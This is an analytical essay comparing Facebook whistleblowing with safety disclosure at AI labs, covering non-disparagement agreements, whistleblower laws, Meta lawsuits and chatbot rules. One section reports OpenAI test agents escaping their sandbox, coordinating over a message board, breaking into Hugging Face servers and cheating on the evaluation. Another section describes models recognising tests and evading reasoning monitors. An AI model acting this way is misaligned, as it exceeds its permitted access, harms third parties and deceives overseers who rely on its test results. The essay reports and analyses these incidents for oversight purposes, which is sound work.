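Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that the charges in the June 2024 open letter from thirteen current and former AI lab employees "feel so thin". The only specific complaint he found in the New York Times' accompanying article came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Newton also complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their fears to particular products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. Hammond, a computer scientist who directs a centre on AI safety at Northwestern University, also thought the letter focused on legal protections at the expense of the dangers.

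Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signatories, including four then working at OpenAI, signed anonymously.

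The agreements that staff signed partly explain why the group's evidence was thin. According to Fortune (2024), Jacob Hilton had signed an agreement not to criticise OpenAI so that he could keep his equity, but Kokotajlo gave up his equity to avoid being bound by the exit terms. This left him freer to criticise than most, though Newton mentions other agreements that staff signed as a condition of working there, which could still have kept him from disclosing documents. No confidentiality agreement would have stopped the group from describing the tests a lab ought to run before a release. Another reason for the thin evidence is that the worst things they feared had not happened. Newton sympathised with people who warn about such things, since journalists often do the same.

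The one specific complaint has held up fairly well. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, also describes a test in India without the safety board's approval, and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it. But the complaint was that a company had skipped a review, and it didn't show that the model had hurt anyone.

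### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran many agents, each a copy of a model working through its own task on a computer, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Some may have been impossible. Agents that were stuck on them got onto the internet and set up a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for help with passing the test. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code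 repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

No person had told the agents to do this, and it did not improve their scores. Most had already got the answers by cheating but expected a check on how they got them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

Part of this account has independent support. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. When the companies compared their findings, the stolen credentials matched, and Hugging Face had found one of OpenAI's server addresses during its investigation. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

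OpenAI also let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers their six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway, though a few refused. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, but with its filters against cyberattacks turned off for these runs.

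The investigation had limits, which the researchers set out clearly:

- OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions. These excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether the planned fixes were adequate.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information. The researchers wrote that, except where they noted it, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
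- They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they could not check it.
- They needed GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it.

The outsiders therefore confirmed what the agents did, but not OpenAI's explanation of why its staff had missed the warning signs. That explanation matters more for the comparison with Facebook. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's own findings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting online when it should not have. On 27 June an alert led responders to similar activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a service in the research environment.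 OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. According to the technical report, the leaders of that response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

Nobody is on record as asking OpenAI to halt the tests and being refused, so executives did not overrule anyone the way Zuckerberg overruled Anna Stepanov. The staff who had the evidence either thought it didn't justify stopping or didn't get it to someone who could stop the tests. A rule about what to do when agents start communicating without permission probably would have helped them, while a more exact measurement might not have.

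OpenAI has since written something close to that rule. It shut down the family of models by 23 July, apart from one version it found six days later, and then stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also paused other training. Automated monitors must now check the reasoning of its more capable models during this kind of testing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. When the most serious alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when responders needed a reason to stop. The rule covers training and testing but does not give the same staff power over a release.

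The incident gave safety staff a documented case with a victim, which the 2024 letter lacked. People can still disagree about what it predicts. When OpenAI tested a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, it found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A manager could reasonably conclude that a released product would be much safer than the July tests suggested. A safety researcher could answer that agents inside the lab attacked Hugging Face, mostly running a model that was never meant for customers, so deciding not to release it would not have prevented the harm.

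### What system cards disclose

Facebook's staff wrote their findings for colleagues, and the public saw many of them only because Haugen copied them. AI labs now publish many of their staff's findings with each model. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in one comparison. In longer conversations it did worse than Opus 5 on requests about surveillance and influence operations, and better on biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has separate sections on whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and deceive users. This is close to what Vykhrest asked for when she urged labs to publish detailed safety tests, including the failures and what they hadn't fully resolved.

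These documents make some kinds of concealment harder. If a lab has published a poor score, its executives can't later claim that nobody knew, and outsiders can ask why if the next model does no better. But a system card gives the company's final position, and usually leaves out whether any staff wanted a delay, who disagreed, and what the company changed as a result. Companies can also choose flattering comparisons. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complained that Google's 217-page safety report on the model compared it with different earlier models on different measures so that Argon always came out ahead.

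### Models that recognise tests

A more basic problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Facebook's users had little reason to change their behaviour during an A/B test, because they generally didn't know they were in one. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, staff will measure a failure rate of 0.2 per cent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 99 per cent, they will measure 0.01 per cent. The system cards would show a twentyfold improvement, even though the failure rate for customers was still 1 per cent.

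Nobody knows how large this distortion is in practice. According to thezvi, Argon shows much more awareness of being tested than its predecessors did, and the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported that the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The company expanded this kind of monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in.

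Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that they were in an evaluation, and they broke the rules to pass it. Test results can therefore exaggerate or hide the danger to customers, which makes safety staff less able than Facebook's data scientists to show how often something will go wrong. Their evidence is stronger when they report that a model has already done something dangerous, because one confirmed case shows that it can happen.

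## What staff can disclose, and what disclosure has achieved

When Haugen gave up on changing Facebook from the inside, she had two advantages that a safety employee at an AI lab may lack. She could read most of the company's research, and her lawyers could point to a law it might have broken.

### How Haugen got the documents out

Facebook's researchers posted their findings on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook that almost any employee could search. Haugen could therefore read studies by teams she had never worked with, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. She photographed the pages on her screen with her phone.

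CBS reported in October 2021 that Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit legal organisation representing Haugen, had filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. No American law stopped Facebook from ranking angry posts higher, but a listed company must not mislead investors about things that matter to them. The complaints therefore compared Facebook's public statements with internal documents that seemed to contradict them.

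Facebook told the public that its software found about 97 per cent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. An internal document estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be true. If people wrote 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removed 40, and its software had found 39 of those first, it could report a rate of 97.5 per cent while 960 posts stayed up. Rosen replied that people should focus on how often users saw hate speech, which was about five views in every 10,000 and falling.

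The SEC had announced no case based on these complaints by the end of 2024. The complaints still gave Haugen some legal protection, because federal law forbids employers from retaliating against someone who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC. No similar protection covers an employee who gives company documents to a newspaper, as Haugen also did. Most other news organisations used the redacted copies her lawyers gave Congress. The New York Times reported that in October 2021 Facebook told staff it would close some integrity discussions to people outside the integrity teams.

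### The same steps at an AI lab

An employee at an AI lab can probably see less than Haugen could. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted some sensitive projects to staff it had cleared to discuss them. Labs have good reasons for this, since a competitor or a foreign government could use stolen research. Haugen's documents mostly embarrassed Facebook, but a report on how a model could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous in itself, and a conscientious employee would hesitate to give it to a reporter.

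A lab may also be better at finding out who leaked. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages and files to identify employees who had access to the leaked information. AIWI relied on published accounts and did not contact the companies.

AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Six involved OpenAI and five xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Reporters can check a claim like that with other insiders, but a company can dispute it more easily than a memo such as Anna Stepanov's, which outsiders can read.

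Going to the board can also be risky. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He says the company had earlier warned him for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

The rules against securities fraud also apply to private companies that sell shares, so an OpenAI employee could tell the SEC that the company had misled its investors about safety. But she would have fewer public statements to compare with internal records than Haugen's lawyers had. Anthropic's prospectus gives its employees more statements to compare. A false statement in it about safety testing could be the basis for a complaint like Haugen's, although the prospectus also lists many dangers, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic hid the risks in general.

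### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Most technology companies require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal the company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals nothing secret. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade employees to mention that it existed.

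Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. AIWI estimates that he risked about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. A researcher with that much at stake might reasonably keep quiet about a danger she wasn't sure of.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days the company dropped the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. Most people have no reason to announce their release, so the small number does not show that OpenAI still holds the others to their promise. But a former employee who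 is unsure whether she is still bound may stay quiet anyway.

The signatories of the June 2024 Right to Warn letter wanted AI companies to commit themselves to four principles:

1. A company would not use agreements, or threats to people's equity, to stop criticism about risks.
2. It would give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
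3. It would let them raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last principle would have protected someone in Haugen's position. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee may think the internal channel has failed when the company was right to reject her argument. The signatories tried to limit this risk by saying that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed.

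The first principle has had the most success. OpenAI had already withdrawn its clause, and Anthropic said in its October 2024 safety framework that it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The framework also let staff report breaches anonymously. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

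Neither company's policy lets staff publish internal documents whenever they disagree with a decision. When Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI, she could criticise its advertising plans, but the policy did not let her show readers what executives had written about them.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most powerful AI models when they report a danger, even if the company has broken no other law. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must reasonably believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company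 has violated the act.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A researcher who thought ChatGPT was making lonely people dependent on it could not use this part of the act. Most engineers outside safety work could not use it either, and the same is true of anyone who went to a newspaper.

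The protection for reporting breaches of the act may be more useful. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a safety employee who sees her company ignore its framework can report a violation without proving that anyone is in danger. But when a company removes a promise from its framework, its employees can no longer report a breach of that promise as a violation of the framework. Anthropic limited what its employees can report in this way, perhaps unintentionally, when it dropped its promise to pause.

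Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, update them every month on any investigation, and normally report disclosures to directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way even if she had not made the report.

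| Rule | Who it covers | What they can report | Where they can report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Suspected breaches of law | Government, or people inside the company who can act |
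| SEC whistleblower rules | Anyone who reports to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress, or people inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act from August 2026 | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases |

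Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would protect many more people than SB 53 does, and would not require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from making staff sign away these rights. But until Congress passes it, an engineer outside California who sees a serious danger that involves no violation of the law has little federal protection.

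The European directive is the only measure in the table that protects some disclosures to the public. A worker can usually go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted within three months, or six in some cases. She can do so at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, so she could report a company's failure to do so as a breach. It is less clear how much the directive helps a researcher in San Francisco.

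### What followed Haugen's disclosures

Haugen may well have influenced the details of the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, because she testified to legislators in both places while they were still working on the text. But AIWI's claim that her testimony "directly shaped" the two laws is too strong. The European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft in May 2021, months before she went public.

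AIWI is also inconsistent about Kokotajlo. In its table of case studies, it credits him and the other signatories with influencing SB 53, but in its newsletter it says the direct link is unknown. AIWI reports that every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect. It also chose its 22 cases from more than 70, so they show that disclosure can work but not how often it does.

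In the United States, Haugen's leak helped start investigations that uncovered other evidence. State attorneys general opened a joint investigation of Instagram in November 2021, two months after the Wall Street Journal published its first stories from her documents. Many of them sued Meta in 2023, and New Mexico brought its own case that December. The lawsuits let states demand documents and question executives under oath to a greater extent than Haugen or Congress had.

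A jury in Santa Fe decided the first part of New Mexico's case on 24 March 2026. PBS reported that the jurors had to determine whether safety statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and another executive had misled users. The jurors counted people under 18 who used the platforms because nobody had properly told them about the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), they found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

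In August, after a second trial, held without a jury, the judge added $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. He had found that Meta's platforms contributed to a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community. The $567 million is for screening, treatment and education over five years, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it to paying for an environmental clean-up. The jury had awarded the other $375 million to punish past conduct.

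The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Haugen's influence on the New Mexico trial was mostly indirect. Jurors asked whether they would see what she had leaked, according to *Haugen's Meta leak palpable in New Mexico trial, despite her not testifying* (Hughes, 2026), but much of the evidence came from elsewhere. The state had run an undercover investigation in which agents created social media accounts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Arturo Béjar testified from his own time at Meta. The judge also relied on presentations from August 2022 and June 2023, which Haugen could not have copied because she left in May 2021. The first reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic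 use over a week.

Other documents in the judgment date from her time at the company, including a June 2019 finding that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. These may have been in her leak, but the state could demand them either way. The judge also needed evidence that no company document could have supplied, such as an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. He found that other companies shared responsibility, naming Snapchat as the main platform for sexual extortion.

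The verdict against YouTube is further evidence that the courts relied on more than what Haugen had said, since her documents came from Facebook. She probably contributed most by showing state lawyers that Meta had relevant research and roughly what to ask for.

These judgments may not last. Meta says it will appeal the New Mexico ruling, according to PBS, and Carter (2026), in *Social Media's Courtroom Losses May Not Last*, doubted that either March verdict would hold up on appeal. New Mexico tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over Meta's own statements and designs instead of users' posts (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). The judge accepted this approach.

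New Mexico won a larger case in September, over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading, including comments on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They rejected the state's claims about how Meta described its efforts to remove harmful content and check facts. A comparison like the one in Haugen's complaint about hate speech can therefore fail to convince a jury, although this jury was considering users, not investors. In October the state won $25 billion, believed to be the largest commercial verdict in American history in nominal dollars, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Meta's $25B Data Privacy Trial Loss*. The award covers more than 43 million violations, at less than $600 each.

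Most of the legal consequences for Meta have come through consumer protection and nuisance law, not the investor complaints Haugen's lawyers began with. This is useful for staff at private AI companies, because if a lab tells users that a product is safe for teenagers while its own tests suggest otherwise, a state attorney general can sue the lab even if it has no public shareholders.

### The August settlement

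On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with most of the states, ending the Oakland trial in its second week. Reported totals ranged from $16.7 billion to $18 billion, mainly because reports counted different parts of the deal. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown.

| Part of the deal | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about young users, from 47 states, Washington, D.C. and three territories | Up to $16.7 billion | $16.7 billion |
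| Older privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica | $459 million | About $17.1 billion |
| Separate settlement with Texas | $1 billion | About $18 billion |

The middle figure matches the $17.1 billion in the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) rounds it down to $17 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement.

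Meta may pay much less than any of these totals. Meta (2026) puts the firm commitment at about $12.7 billion over ten years. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The firm part is about $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Arab News, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*). The four states in the Oakland trial had been seeking roughly $200 billion, according to Schwartz's *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal*.

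A settlement does not establish that the accusations were true. Meta denied all wrongdoing, Scientific American reported, and a company that expects to win may still settle because losing would cost too much. The deal also stopped evidence from coming out. Zuckerberg had been expected to testify, and Béjar had just told the court that Zuckerberg's 2021 reply to Haugen was untrue, Michigan Public reported.

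The product changes are more impressive than the money. Meta agreed to prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use and to set a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. A few years earlier, managers had refused George Volichenko's team a much milder default reminder because of its effect on core metrics. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation. An independent auditor will test whether Meta complies and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. An employee whose managers ignored her findings would have welcomed such an outsider, but the auditor arrives five years after Haugen left and will look only at the terms of this agreement.

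### Whether companies respond by studying less

Haugen's leak also gave Meta a reason to control its researchers more closely. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had both studied virtual reality for the company, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that its lawyers had restricted and altered research on children's safety. Citing documents that they and other current and former employees had given Congress, The Washington Post reported that after the 2021 leak, Meta's lawyers had suggested two ways to make sensitive research less risky for the company. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that legal privilege might keep the findings out of court, or write up their results more vaguely.

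Sattizahn gave an example from Germany, where a teenager told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his superiors ordered the team to delete the recording. Meta replied that privacy law can require a company to delete information about children under 13 if it lacks a parent's consent. It also said that the employees had chosen documents to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

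The privacy rule exists and might explain one deletion. But the main allegation was that lawyers removed questions and softened findings, and the number of approved studies doesn't show whether they did. A company could approve 180 studies and still keep its researchers from studying the topics most likely to lead to lawsuits.

Meta stopped Project Mercury, which is often cited as another example, before Haugen leaked anything. In 2020 the company worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to a court filing by American school districts, which Reuters reported in November 2025, people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and told staff that media coverage of the company had influenced the results, but some of its researchers disagreed. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, later said the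 company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

Stone's objection could be right, because participants know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. But Meta could have tried to improve the study. Hunt Allcott and colleagues had already paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found a small improvement in wellbeing, so Mercury's result was plausible. JawaPos' *Kekalahan Hukum Meta Ancam Masa Depan Riset AI* (2026) mentions a halted study with similar findings in its account of the spring trials, and reports that Meta's lawyers called some of the research outdated and misleading when taken out of context.

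Mercury shows that Meta was willing to drop unwelcome research even when it had little reason to expect a leak. The 2021 disclosures probably strengthened an existing habit, and it would be unfair to blame Haugen for all the restrictions that followed.

AI labs could react the same way. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* notes that AI companies study how their models behave, but that there is much less public information on how the products affect people who use them every day. AIWI's list includes a report that OpenAI held back research on AI's economic harms while publishing more flattering work. But in October 2025 OpenAI volunteered that each week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That OpenAI counted these users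 suggests it was not trying to know as little as possible, though plaintiffs' lawyers can now use the number.

Whether such research continues depends partly on what courts punish. In New Mexico, Meta's internal research hurt its case because the company had told the public something more reassuring. A lab can avoid that problem by publishing what it finds. It can also try to avoid it by not doing the research, but this offers limited protection because a negligent company can be liable for dangers it should have discovered.

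The law already makes it hard for labs to avoid studying some risks. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, and the EU requires OpenAI to look for risks that ChatGPT poses to users' mental wellbeing. American law has no general requirement to look for risks to mental wellbeing. A lab can therefore more easily drop research on whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier or more dependent than tests of whether it could help someone build weapons, and SB 53 would give little protection to an employee who objects.

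## Meta's own AI products as a test of the comparison

Meta now builds advanced AI models, which allows a rough test of why Facebook overruled its integrity staff. Mark Zuckerberg still runs the company and controls most of the shareholder votes, and most of its revenue still comes from advertising. If his control and the reliance on advertising led executives to overrule staff, they should also be rejecting safety proposals for Meta's AI products. If the cause was the News Feed, where changes that reduced harm tended to reduce comments and reshares, staff who work on a chatbot might get more of their proposals accepted.

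The test has limits. Meta is one company, and a repeat of the old pattern would not show whether its structure or Zuckerberg's judgement was the cause, because neither has changed. Its chatbots are also not completely different from its feeds, since Meta can want people to spend more time on either. Much of the evidence comes from leaks and from documents that a state's lawyers chose for a lawsuit, so, like Haugen's files, it can't show how often Meta refuses proposals.

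### The Responsible AI team

Facebook set up a team to study the effects of its algorithms in April 2018, just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, gave the job to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through the company's ads and News Feed. Hao (2021) reports in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an MIT Technology Review article, that the team began with five people and became Responsible AI in 2020, when it merged with a group working on data privacy. Members hoped it would eventually be able to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. One early idea was to detect comments expressing extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to see them. But former employees said it was hard to get money or support for work that didn't help Facebook grow.

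In September 2018, three weeks after President Trump accused the platforms of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero to discuss bias in AI. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and staff. Hao argues that Zuckerberg wanted to protect Facebook from political attacks and regulation. Facebook denied this and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". Whatever the motive, the work was useful, because Facebook was running thousands of models and had checked almost none of them for bias.

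The team's main product was Fairness Flow, a tool for comparing a model's accuracy across groups of users. Facebook didn't require any product team to use it. Its guidelines also conflicted with the views of the policy department under Joel Kaplan, whose staff objected to models that affected conservatives more than liberals. Suppose conservatives post 60 false health claims and liberals post 20, and a model catches half of each, or 30 and 10. Under the guidelines this is fair, because the model treats false claims alike whoever posts them. Facebook could satisfy the policy staff's objection by letting 20 more of the conservatives' false claims through, but the model would then catch 20 claims in total instead of 40.

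One former researcher, speaking anonymously, told Hao that Kaplan's staff had blocked a medical misinformation detector for this reason, after the detector noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesman for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern of such decisions and would not comment on the record about retraining the models.

Hao also wrote that Facebook had never given this team, or any other, the job of changing its recommendation systems to limit misinformation. That claim is too strong if it means nobody worked on the problem, because integrity staff had tested and proposed several ranking changes. Her account is more useful as an example of how a safety team can lose influence without having its requests refused. Zuckerberg gave Quiñonero's team more resources, but to work on a problem that had little to do with why the feed spread falsehoods.

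Meta later broke up its Responsible AI team. For the UK's AI Safety Summit at the start of November 2023, Meta (2023) said that it continued to invest in the team. On 18 November the company confirmed that it was dispersing the members, saying it wanted them closer to the development of core products, according to Reuters (2023). Most went to the generative AI group, and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta had already disbanded a separate Responsible Innovation team, which examined ethical problems with its products, while cutting costs in 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported.

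The stated reason resembles the one Facebook gave for dissolving Civic Integrity. But Schroepfer had told Hao that "the central team is still needed" to keep up with the research, even when product teams take on more of this work. Meta did not publicly explain why the central team was no longer needed.

### The chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a leaked rulebook of more than 200 pages for the people building Meta's chatbots. One rule made it acceptable for the bots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Under the standards, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*.

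Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said such content "never should have been allowed", The Decoder reported. The company later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers.

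Nobody is known to have objected to these rules and been overruled. The people whose job was to catch such a passage approved it. Perhaps they missed it among 200 pages, which would fit Meta's explanation that the approval was an error. Or they may have thought that the company wanted permissive rules. Either way, the review failed, and Meta corrected the rules only when a reporter found the passage.

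### The AI companions

There is better evidence of a dispute between staff and executives over Meta's AI companions, chatbots with personalities that users can talk to as friends or romantic partners. Meta had planned from early on for teenagers to use its generative AI products. In October 2023 it told Senator Ed Markey that the products would offer everyone who used them, "teens included", new ways to have fun (Meta, 2023). It released the companions in early 2024.

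New Mexico's attorney general obtained Meta employees' emails and messages for a lawsuit in which a jury later found that the company had broken consumer protection law. A filing that quoted them became public on 26 January 2026. The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its integrity staff's recommendations and refused to impose reasonable limits. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes documents that give this allegation mixed support.

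| Date | Source of the account | Content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed |
| February 2024 | An employee relaying Zuckerberg's views | Block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and adults' romances with characters under 18 |
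| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and "non-censorship" |
| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use |
| Not given | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | He thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise |

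Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking", and said that even the documents it chose showed Zuckerberg opposing explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. If the February message is accurate, Stone is right about Zuckerberg's position, and Sinha and Davis got the restriction they wanted on adults' use of underage characters.

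The staff who asked for parental controls did not get them. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, "stating Mark decision". This is weaker evidence than Anna Stepanov's 2020 memo, because Stepanov had taken her proposals to Zuckerberg herself, while this employee was repeating the account of other managers, who could have exaggerated how firm he was. Still, two employees discussing their work in private had little reason to invent the refusal.

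Zuckerberg's reported reasons differed from those of 2020. The passages Reuters quoted from the documents do not mention a fall in engagement, and the meeting summary cites a principle about choice. That principle can justify letting adults have racier conversations, but it is a poor argument against parental controls, which give parents a choice. Meta may also have wanted teenagers to use the companions more, but these documents do not prove it.

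The restrictions Zuckerberg did accept seem to have worked badly. In April 2025, more than a year after the meeting, the Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version. This went further than the parental controls staff had wanted two years earlier, but followed press investigations and a backlash in Congress, and came shortly before the New Mexico trial.

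### The delay of Muse

In a September 2026 post about whether the industry should slow down, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

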